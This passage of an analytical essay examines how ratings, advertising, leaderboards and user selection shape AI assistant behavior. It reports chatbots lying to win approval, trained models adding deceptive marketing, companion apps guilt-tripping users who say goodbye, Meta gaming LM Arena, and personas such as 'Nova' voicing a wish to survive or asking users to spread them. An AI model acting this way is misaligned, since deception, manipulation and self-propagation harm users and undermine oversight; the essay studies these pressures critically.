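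Suppose that none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot admits this, and the shopper buys nothing and scores 0. A dishonest chatbot claims that one of them does. The shopper is 90 percent sure that this is true, and expects a score of 0.8 if it is:

expected score before the outcome = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62

score after the outcome = −1

Lying earns the chatbot a higher immediate rating than telling the truth (0.62 versus 0) but a lower hindsight rating (−1 versus 0). The chatbot's claims can raise the shopper's hopes, but they don't change the specifications used in the simulation. A flawed simulation would make some hindsight ratings wrong, but the chatbot couldn't improve them by exaggerating.

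Liang and colleagues then had 200 real people each shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after deciding, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

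People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so a company choosing between them on immediate ratings would have had no reason to pick the better-trained one. The first chatbot's negative score means that its users would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues' model rules out this outcome by assuming that users correctly predict their benefit.

This method suits shopping because a television can be checked against its specification sheet. Nobody can look up how a marriage would have gone if one partner had ignored a chatbot's advice to leave, and a simulation would depend heavily on the opinions built into it. The method can also make a chatbot too cautious. People in the experiment who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot would not be penalized for talking someone out of a good purchase. For some kinds of work, companies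 could use real outcomes instead, such as returned goods or bugs that turn up weeks after an AI wrote the code.

### The charge of paternalism

If a company gives a thumbs-up less weight, it overrides the user's own judgment, and critics can reasonably call this paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the preferences of the planning self as the person's "actual" ones. But plans can be foolish too. Someone who meant to go to bed but stayed up talking until two may have had the best evening of their week, and it isn't obvious that a software company should favor the original plan.

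Relying on an AI's judgment can also be sensible, as it probably is when a tired parent lets a chatbot choose between two similar insurance policies. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings they found might reflect a robust human desire to defer, noting that children defer to parents and that adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. They also don't regard every lost skill as a loss of power, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

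Hindsight feedback answers much of this objection because the user is still the judge, answering the same question later, when they know more. A company that relies on immediate ratings also takes a side, because it favors the user's opinion right after a pleasant chat over their opinion after a month of living with the advice. An assistant that defers to the user can also earn good ratings in hindsight. If the parent is still content with the policy after making a claim, the rating will reflect that.

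The objection is stronger when someone wants to take away a product that people like and understand. Feeling understood is a real benefit, and an adult might reasonably accept a drop of 0.19 points in social satisfaction for it. Ibrahim and colleagues' result is a good reason to tell users about the possible drop, but a weak reason to deny them the choice. Sharma and colleagues also warn that an AI can disempower users by substituting its own values for theirs, even with good intentions, so a chatbot that lectured people about their real interests would be a poor remedy.

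Later ratings don't help people who never discover the harm. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, most users who had acted on beliefs distorted by the AI expressed continued belief rather than regret. A company has to overrule these users to count their conversations as failures, but it can do so on a question of fact rather than values. For example, a man who believes the police are following him presumably wants to know whether they are.

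## What advertising, subscriptions and public rankings reward

A company that puts its users' long-term benefit ahead of their immediate approval may gain or lose money, depending on how its customers pay. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue: advertising, consumer subscriptions, business products, and a pay-per-use API. An extra hour of conversation can cost the company money under one of these arrangements and earn it money under another.

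### What another hour is worth

Suppose someone uses an assistant for h hours a month, and each hour costs the company c in computing. The person might pay a flat fee F, see ads that bring in a per hour, or pay a price p per hour. The company's monthly profit is then:

flat subscription: F − ch

advertising: (a − c)h

payment by use: (p − c)h

If a subscription costs $20 a month and computing costs 20 cents an hour, a subscriber who talks to the assistant for 20 hours a month costs the company $4 and leaves it $16. Each extra hour reduces that profit by 20 cents, so the company earns the most from subscribers who use the assistant little, as long as they renew. Counting only the next month's profit, an extra hour pays for itself if it raises the chance of renewal by more than 0.20/16, or 1.25 percentage points. A flat fee therefore favors an assistant that solves problems quickly, but the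 company still has some reason to encourage daily use.

An extra hour of conversation may make or lose money for a company that sells ads. If the hour contains ten ads, one ad in a hundred gets a click, and advertisers pay $1 a click, the company takes in an average of 10 cents. It loses 10 cents if computing costs 20 cents an hour, but makes 5 cents if computing costs fall to 5 cents. Cheaper computing therefore gives the company a stronger incentive to prolong conversations.

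OpenAI's ad revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than $1 per user a year, or about 2 cents a week, though the average includes subscribers and people in countries without ads. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an option for free users to turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. We would expect this if messages without ads mainly cost OpenAI money.

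The time users spend chatting doesn't bring in much ad money by itself either. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. So an hour spent comparing laptops is worth far more to OpenAI than an hour spent talking about a divorce, and the company would gain from an assistant that often turned conversations toward things to buy.

When customers pay by use, every extra hour of use earns the seller money as long as the price exceeds the cost, so the seller gains from long answers and unnecessary steps. But customers see the bill and can switch to a model that does the job in fewer words. Incentives can also conflict between a model's maker and the companies that build on it. If an app pays for a model by use and charges its own users a flat fee, long conversations increase the model maker's profit and reduce the app's.

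### Ads in ChatGPT and Google's assistants

OpenAI began testing ads on February 9, 2026, for American adults on ChatGPT's Free plan and its low-priced Go plan. By October 21 it offered ads in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Plus, Pro and business plans have no ads.

According to OpenAI's rules, ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The company labels ads as sponsored, separates them visually from the answers, and does not let advertisers read conversations. When the test began, it also excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept ads away from health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that OpenAI checks whether a conversation suits advertising, partly to avoid emotionally vulnerable moments. One of the company's examples of a successful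 advertiser is WeightWatchers, so it isn't obvious where it draws the line on health.

If OpenAI enforces these rules, it earns no ad revenue directly from spending an evening comforting a lonely user. It could still earn some indirectly if the user returns the next day to ask about running shoes.

The rule on independent answers stops advertisers from buying recommendations. OpenAI could follow it and still compare two versions of ChatGPT and release the one whose users click on more ads. The company says it optimizes answers for helpfulness, which would rule this out, but outsiders can't see which measurements decide a release. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it did not publish the measures.

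OpenAI is also creating more places for ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model works out what a user wants over several messages and runs the auction among advertisers. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reports that in October the company was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request, so more requests would mean more ad space to sell. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes another test, in which clicking an ad opens a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. People may trust this agent as they trust ChatGPT, even though it presumably works for the seller.

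Google started with AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. At the end of October it extended ads there to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions, according to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026). Google labels these ads too, and says people click on them about as often as on ordinary product results. Its privacy policy now lets information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts shape the ads in AI Mode (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*).

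Google has been slower to put ads in the Gemini app. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for them, but Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini* reports that within months another executive was "not ruling them out." In December, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) described a DeepMind job listing that points to ads based on users' conversations. Google may be cautious partly because ads shown too early in a conversation can feel intrusive and create what one of its vice presidents called "a trust problem," according to PPC Land. Showing them later avoids that problem but also makes longer conversations more valuable.

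Assistants encouraged people to keep talking well before any of this. *DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 models for "dark patterns," designs that lead people to do things they didn't intend. Each model answered 660 prompts, and other AI models judged the answers. Dark patterns appeared in 48 percent of conversations on average, ranging from 30 to 61 percent by model. Meta's Llama 3 70B showed user-retention behavior, such as trying to befriend the user, on 97 percent of the prompts that tested for it. Sycophancy was the rarest pattern, at 13 percent.

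These prompts were meant to bring out bad behavior, so the rates don't apply to everyday use, and newer models have replaced all 14. But the result suggests that engagement-seeking can arise without ads. Llama 3 70B is an open-weight model that anyone can run without showing ads or paying Meta by the hour. It may have learned its friendliness from human writing or from raters who preferred friendly answers.

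### Training on an audience's approval

Sellers can also use AI to write their advertising, and train the AI on what customers choose. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this for sales, elections and social media. The title refers to a Scott Alexander essay in which Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. For each of 1,024 training items per task, the procedure had three steps:

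1. The model wrote two versions of the message.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on the versions and chose one.
3. Gradient descent trained the model to imitate the version that most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict their comments.

This is training on audience approval, much like OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings. Nothing in the objective rewarded deception.

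The abstract reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. Each gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained self rose above 50 percent, not a measure of actual sales or votes. The first two pairs combine results from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales increased misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent, and the run with 22.3 percent more election disinformation gained 2.4 points in vote share, not 4.9.

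The following results all come from text feedback, so each gain belongs with the harm beside it.

| Task and model | Contests won against untrained version | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
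| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The 14 percent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in every 1,024. When El and Zou checked the untrained model's pitches three times, the results varied by more than that. There is much stronger evidence of a rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, where the number of posts containing it went from about 17 to 49. But Llama's disinformation on social media fell, the only decrease among the five kinds of harm that El and Zou measured in each model.

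"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what they counted, which was any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78.

The main limitation is the audience, whose 20 members included fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language again rose, by 18 and 19 percent on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

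El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56.2 percent of 925 choices, so the sales gain carries over to humans. But nobody in either test received the product. One trained model invented a "soft and flexible silicone material" for a watch case, and a real customer could return the case if it turned out to be hard plastic. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize such inventions. Their results apply best to claims that the audience never gets to check, which are more common in politics than in sales of products like watch cases.

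### How votes become a ranking

Public rankings also measure an audience's approval, but developers and customers use them to compare finished models. The best known is LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the more helpful one. The site turns these votes into scores like the Elo ratings of chess players. If model A has a score of A and model B a score of B:

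chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51 percent. In El and Zou's test, real people preferred the trained model's pitches 56.2 percent of the time, which would put it about 43 points ahead of the same model before training.

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had reached second place on LM Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Those users had voted on an experimental version tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. Meta released a different version for the public to download, and it ranked 32nd when LM Arena added it. The site's organizers said Meta had not followed their policy as they expected, and they changed the rules.

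*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that a few large companies could test many models and publish only the scores they liked. Such testing can inflate a score even if the variants are equally good. If luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models will appear, on average, about 20 points better than it is. If the variants do differ, the company also selects for whatever voters like.

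The organizers replied that any developer could submit models for testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests that the imbalance may have grown gradually from design choices and concessions to big providers, and does not accuse the organizers of planning it.

LM Arena also tries to separate substance from presentation, and in 2025 it made this "style control" its default. The site counts features such as an answer's length, headings, lists and bold type, and estimates from all the votes how much each one helps:

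log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + b × (difference in style)

Here b is the estimated effect of style. Suppose A wins 60 percent of its votes against B, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. If longer answers account for 50 of those points, the controlled lead is 20 points, or a 53 percent win rate. The correction is imperfect because thoroughness can make a long answer better. It also works only for features the site can measure, and flattery is much harder to measure than the number of headings.

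Rankings still mattered to OpenAI in December 2025, when Altman's "code red" memo called for better use of user signals to reach the top of them. They probably matter less to ordinary users, since someone who first tries an assistant inside WhatsApp has not consulted a ranking. But a ranking can influence which model a company builds, and everyone who uses the product then gets the style that voters on the ranking site preferred. People also have reasons to manipulate rankings, and researchers are still working on the problem, as in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026).

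### Competition when buyers can't see inside

Competition should correct these pressures if customers notice bad behavior and leave. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) built an economic model in which whether competition does so depends on how transparent AI is to its buyers.

In the model, firms own machines run by AI software. Each machine uses electricity to produce output. The first h units go to building new machines with the same software, and the rest becomes goods for people. Under efficient production, each machine builds exactly one replacement, so h is 1. If a small error raises h to 1.01, the faulty machines multiply slightly faster than the others and leave slightly less for people.

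If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine contains, they pay less for the faulty ones. Firms then use those machines less, and they die out. If buyers see only a noisy signal of how much a machine produces, they often can't distinguish a slightly faulty machine from a good one. Smaller faults bring a smaller advantage in multiplying, but the market's penalty shrinks even faster. For a fault of size ε, a simplified version is:

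net advantage of the faulty machine = ε − kε²

The number k measures how closely buyers can monitor machines. If k is 10, the market eliminates faults larger than 0.1 and lets smaller ones spread. If k is 100, the limit falls to 0.01, but no finite k brings the limit to zero. Ely and Szentes prove that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable outcome is that machines build only machines and people get nothing.

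That outcome doesn't carry over to chatbots, which can't order their own replacements. A chatbot's fault spreads only if users or companies reward it, and companies can retrain a model once they find the fault. But here too, buyers punish large, visible faults much more reliably than small, hidden ones. An assistant that insulted its users would lose them within weeks, but one that agreed with them slightly too often might gain users, as HH did.

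Ads themselves are easy to see, so competition might limit them. Perplexity, an AI search company, cut back its experiments with ads partly over concerns about users' trust, according to The Keyword's *Google Outlines AI Ads Strategy as Gemini Hits 750M Users*. But competition has not stopped ads from spreading. Google began to consider them for Gemini after OpenAI put them in ChatGPT, though Google also had its own reasons, since advertising is its main business.

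A slight bias toward purchases in the answers would be much harder to notice. If ChatGPT suggested buying something in 12 percent of conversations instead of 10, no single user could tell. Independent testers could test for this by sending the same few thousand questions to accounts with and without ads, using the same model for both, and counting how often the answers suggest buying something. They would have to repeat the test over time, because a bias that came from choosing among model versions would also affect paying subscribers, so comparing the accounts once would miss it.

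## Which user-created characters and personas spread

On a character platform, users write the characters and other users choose among millions of them, whereas OpenAI picked HH from a handful of candidates that its own engineers had made. The best-studied platform is Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) cites figures of more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, over half of them aged 24 or younger.

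### How a character finds its users

A user can create a character by writing only a name and a greeting, the message that opens every conversation. A tagline, a description and a longer definition are optional. The company's language model uses this text to generate the character's replies. Other people find the character through search, the home page or a shared link, and its page shows a running count of its use.

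The spread of user-created characters comes close to open selection. The characters vary widely. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 5.76 million of them, made by about 338,000 creators. Copying takes little effort, because someone who sees a cold billionaire character doing well can write a colder one the same evening. Creators also get feedback quickly. On Character.AI, they can see a character's usage count rise within hours, while Meta took about a month to produce each new version of the model behind its chat characters. If search and recommendations favor characters with high counts, success also brings new visitors.

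The company still controls the model that plays every character, and it can change the filters for all of them at once. Lee and Joseph found that only 33 percent of characters had a long description and only 4 percent had a definition, so much of what a character does must come from the shared model. Users who choose a character because it is cold can therefore still get an eager one. One Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' study complained that a character had proposed marriage after a single compliment.

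### What people create and what they use

Lee and Joseph collected about three million characters between July 2024 and January 2025, starting from the creators featured on the home page and following the links between users. Use was extremely uneven. The median character had 373 chats, while 1.6 percent of characters accounted for more than 80 percent of all chats. These were the ten most used:

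| Character | Chats (millions) | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Scaramouche | 457 | Villain from a video game |
| Sukuna | 333 | Villain from an anime series |
| Levi Ackerman | 286 | Soldier from an anime series |
| Alice the Bully | 259 | School bully |
| Ghost | 235 | Soldier from a video game |
| Katsuki Bakugo | 234 | Hot-tempered anime hero |
| Billionaire CEO | 215 | Rich stranger |
| Isekai narrator | 210 | Storyteller for adventures in another world |
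| Psychologist | 197 | Therapist |
| Itoshi Rin | 182 | Anime athlete, cast as the user's boyfriend |

Scaramouche, Sukuna, Alice and Bakugo all greet the user with an insult or a threat, and together account for 49 percent of the chats in the table. The Psychologist, the only character whose job is to help, accounts for 8 percent. People who want an assistant to take their side in a real quarrel may still enjoy a villain who calls them a fool, since a story needs conflict and nothing real is at stake.

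The list probably leaves out some very popular characters, because Lee and Joseph randomly sampled at most five characters per creator. Kieserman and colleagues, who collected their data between April and August 2025, found an anime teacher character with 842 million interactions. Lee and Joseph treat the site's counter as a count of chats, while Kieserman and colleagues treat it as a count of messages. If it counts messages, a few thousand devoted users could make a character rank above one that many more people have tried.

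A common type of character will fill the top places in a list of favorites even if people choose at random, so the list alone doesn't show what users select for. Kieserman and colleagues therefore compared 1,468 popular English-language characters with another 1,000 drawn at random. The popular group combined the 1,000 characters with the most interactions and the 1,000 with the most upvotes, with duplicates removed. Researchers then read the descriptions and recorded the kind of relationship each one set up, while a language model identified characters from existing fiction and other fandoms.

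| Feature of the description | Popular characters | Random characters | Popular ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized crime | 8% | 3% | 2.7 |
| Obsessive or jealous attachment | 18% | 9% | 2.0 |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% | 1.8 |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% | 1.6 |
| School setting | 20% | 14% | 1.4 |
| Romantic or sexual relationship | 63% | 51% | 1.2 |
| Clearly non-romantic relationship | 5% | 6% | 0.8 |
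| Existing fiction or fandom | 39% | 57% | 0.7 |

Romance is the most common feature of popular characters, largely because creators write so much of it. Relative to what creators write, use is skewed much more toward danger, jealousy and domination than toward romance. These features often appear together, as in a character called "Mafia Boss Fling," so the comparison can't show which of them attracts people. Violence might spread only because it often accompanies what users want, a powerful man who is devoted to them.

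The low ratio for existing fiction is less certain. The researchers started from the site's own list of characters, which lacked some popular ones from franchises such as Harry Potter. Six of the ten characters in Lee and Joseph's table come from games or anime. Fans may also write hundreds of versions of the same hero, and hardly anyone uses most of them.

Both studies analyzed what creators wrote, not what happened in the conversations, so their findings describe the supply of characters. Lee and Joseph's annotators judged that the user had less power than the other characters in 43 percent of sampled greetings and more power in only 17 percent. Popular romance novels have similar plots, and readers who enjoy them don't necessarily want a partner like the ones in the books. Some Reddit users described gentler uses, such as talking to a parent-like character or rehearsing situations that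 had once triggered a mental health crisis. Others worried about spending most of the day on the site.

### How popularity feeds on itself

Running totals of chats favor older characters. A character that drew a million chats a month for two years and now draws almost none still shows 24 million, while a three-month-old character drawing two million a month shows only 6 million. To measure which characters users choose now, researchers would have to record the totals at two different times and compare the increases.

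Showing people how popular something is can also make it more popular. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

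When people could see the download counts, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. A song that ranked 26th when people chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. The effect was stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, as a site does when it ranks its characters by use.

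A simple model shows how far luck alone can go. Suppose two equally appealing characters each start with one chat, and every new visitor chooses between them in proportion to their past chats:

chance of choosing A = A's chats / (A's chats + B's chats)

In the long run, every split of the chats between the two characters is equally likely, so half the time one character ends up with more than three-quarters of them, even though neither is better.

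This makes any one character's rank weak evidence of what people want. Kieserman and colleagues' comparison is more reliable because it covers 1,468 characters, so luck that lifts one over another should largely cancel out. It won't cancel out completely if creators imitate whatever is already popular. For example, if a few mafia boss characters became popular by luck, creators could make thousands more, and users could learn to search for them.

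### Apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They ran this test 200 times on each app and checked the replies for emotional pressure, such as guilt, neediness or a hint that the user would miss something by leaving.

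| App | Goodbyes met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31 percent. Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way, but it differs from the other apps in too many respects to prove that its business model is the reason.

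To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five kinds of pressure to stay. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

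| Companion's reply | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

When users said goodbye, a chatbot reply hinting at one more thing to say drew about 16 times as many messages as a neutral farewell, without making people more inclined to quit. People stayed because they were curious, though they didn't expect to enjoy the conversation more. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the hint made an impulse to continue more likely but added nothing to the value of the visit. A company that tested this reply would see longer sessions and perhaps no loss of users, so its engagement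 and retention figures would give it no reason to drop the reply. People readily noticed and disliked replies in which the character grabbed the user's arm or pleaded with them to stay, so users might drive those replies out of the market.

The gain was only 82 seconds, and nobody measured whether people came back the next day. Many of those who kept writing were just being polite. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that curiosity had less effect when people thought they were being manipulated, so the trick might become less effective as people get used to it.

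The apps don't seem to have perfected these replies through testing. If they had, we would expect the most effective kind to be the most common. Hints of something more to say were the most effective, but they made up only about 16 percent of the manipulative replies, while "leaving already?" made up 34 percent. Users' taste in characters may partly explain the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and many popular characters are possessive. A character described as a jealous mafia boss may block the door because that fits the role.

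### Replika's romance feature and Character.AI's age limit

Replika gives each user a single companion instead of a choice among millions. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, launched it in 2017 after building a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died. De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

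In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children among other reasons. The company soon removed erotic roleplay for everyone. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reacted with something like grief. In March the company restored the feature, but only for people who had joined before February. Like the fans of GPT-4o, these users got a company to restore a behavior it had decided to drop.

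Users can be attached to a companion they don't find pleasant. Lee and Joseph cite research on users whose Replika talked about its own worries. Some saw this as a sign of a balanced relationship and others felt they had a stressful new dependent, but both groups might have opened the app every day.

Character.AI faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers, and in November 2025 it barred people under 18 from open-ended chat. Both large studies collected their data before then, so their rankings partly reflect teenagers' tastes. Kieserman and colleagues suspect that young users explain why school settings are more common among popular characters. If so, these characters should have lost traffic after the ban, but their running totals wouldn't show the drop because those totals can only rise.

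Earlier restrictions give some idea of how adults respond. When Character.AI tightened its filters on sexual content, Reddit users complained far more often about getting too little of it than too much, and some exchanged tips for evading the filters. Kieserman and colleagues warn that strict limits could send users to less regulated sites. Characters on Character.AI would then become milder, partly because the people who wanted more sexual ones had left.

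### Nova, Stella and Sydney

A persona can also spread without a platform. The AI researcher Raymond Douglas points out that a language model can continue a conversation as almost any character, and that the earlier text narrows down which one. When people post striking conversations online, he argues, the posts can enter the training data of later models. Other users also learn from the posts what to expect, and then write messages that bring out the same character.

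Douglas's example is "Nova," a name that AI personas often used when they told people they wanted to survive and to have others hear about them. Douglas also imagines "Stella," a persona that also believes it is conscious but denies this to the user and asks them to delete the conversation. Nova attracts attention, while Stella could be appearing now without anyone hearing of it. Selection should therefore favor personas that are vocal, provocative and persistent.

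Suppose two personas, Nova and Stella, each appear in 1,000 conversations, and users post 10 percent of Nova's but only 0.1 percent of Stella's. The public then sees 100 conversations with Nova and one with Stella, though the two are equally common. This biases what people hear about, but it becomes selection only if the posts make Nova appear more often in later conversations. The argument needs evidence for that effect.

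The best evidence comes from Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. Sydney threatened several users and declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter. Microsoft restricted it within days, but many people had already published their conversations. In August 2024 a Twitter user got Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to write a rant about Roose in Sydney's voice. Meta had not built Sydney, so the model most likely learned the persona from articles and transcripts.

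This shows that a persona can outlive the product it came from, but not that it has become more common. The user was trying to bring Sydney out, and a model trained on enough text about Barack Obama can imitate him just as well. The model was also a base model, meaning it had no post-training. Douglas adds that the same model took on the persona of Jabberwacky, a chatbot from the 1990s, with apparently little prompting. That is stronger evidence for the argument, but it is an anecdote. A proper test would train two copies of a model, one with the Sydney transcripts and one without, and count how often each adopts the Sydney persona unprompted.

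### Personas that ask users to spread them

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes personas that go further than Nova by persuading people to help them spread. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts and found a recurring pattern in which users reported that an AI had "awakened," began posting its writings about spirals and consciousness, and often started a project on its behalf. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30 percent of cases reached this last stage.

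Many of the projects produced copies. People shared "seeds," which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas, and "spores," which are files for restoring one particular persona, sometimes in another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. Some users also published long manifestos, hoping that future models would be trained on them.

Lopez calls most of these personas parasitic because they reinforced their users' false beliefs, but also found harmless cases and some in which the AI seems to have helped prevent a suicide. One reader objected that "parasite" is the wrong word for something people take up willingly. If users believe a conscious being needs their help, the reader argued, posting its messages is misguided kindness, and researchers should study the belief rather than the style of the text. Lopez replied that a persona can be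 parasitic even if people spread it willingly, since a drug can also make people glad to spread a habit that harms them. The reader's point still helps predict which personas spread, because a seed spreads only if someone decides to post it, and people's beliefs influence that decision.

Lopez's cases are good evidence that such personas exist and that people copy them. They don't show how common the personas are, because Lopez did not draw a random sample. Lopez assumes that ChatGPT has 190 million daily users, so even 2,000 accounts would be about one in 100,000. However, most people with such a persona may never post about it.

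The timing suggests that OpenAI's choice of model mattered more than the personas' ability to spread. Lopez traced nearly all the cases to ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o, and saw them multiply in early April 2025, just after an update in late March. They declined in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The seeds were still online, but the new default model was apparently less likely to produce such personas unprompted.

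The personas' similarity does not prove copying either. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that get AI agents to pass them on to other agents. Texts that had survived several rounds of selection often mentioned consciousness, persistence and resonance, much like Lopez's personas. But these themes were about as common when a language model wrote new texts for the same purpose, without selection. Removing the themes made the ideas spread less well on average, so the themes probably help somewhat, but models seem to produce them mainly because they associate them with spreading ideas. Thousands of users could therefore meet similar personas without any of them having seen a seed.

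In the same experiments, harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all transmission. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no sign that any had been very successful. These results concern agents persuading one another, and a lonely person may be easier or harder to persuade.

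*Persona Parasitology*, an essay from early 2026, argues that the underlying pattern of ideas is what spreads, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona might sincerely wish its user well and still belong to a pattern that harms the user as it spreads. The essay also predicts that the harm depends on how the pattern spreads. A pattern that relies on a long private relationship needs the user to stay well enough to keep talking, while one that spreads through public posts can do more damage, as long as the user posts before the damage prevents it.

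If this is right, distinct types should have developed by about now. According to the essay, continued uniformity in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Collecting more cases from Reddit would not fairly test the prediction about harm, because people in quiet, private relationships with a persona seldom post about them, while dramatic breakdowns attract attention. The public cases would therefore look worse than the private ones even if both were equally harmful.

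## Selection for low price and for autonomy

Someone who needs an AI to read 50,000 invoices overnight cares about accuracy, price, and whether the AI can finish without a person watching, but little about its personality. Buyers therefore reward low price and autonomy, and selecting for either can also spread other traits.

### Falling prices

The cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark (a standard test) has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The estimate, made for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a reasoning model from OpenAI could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, an exam of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's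 GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

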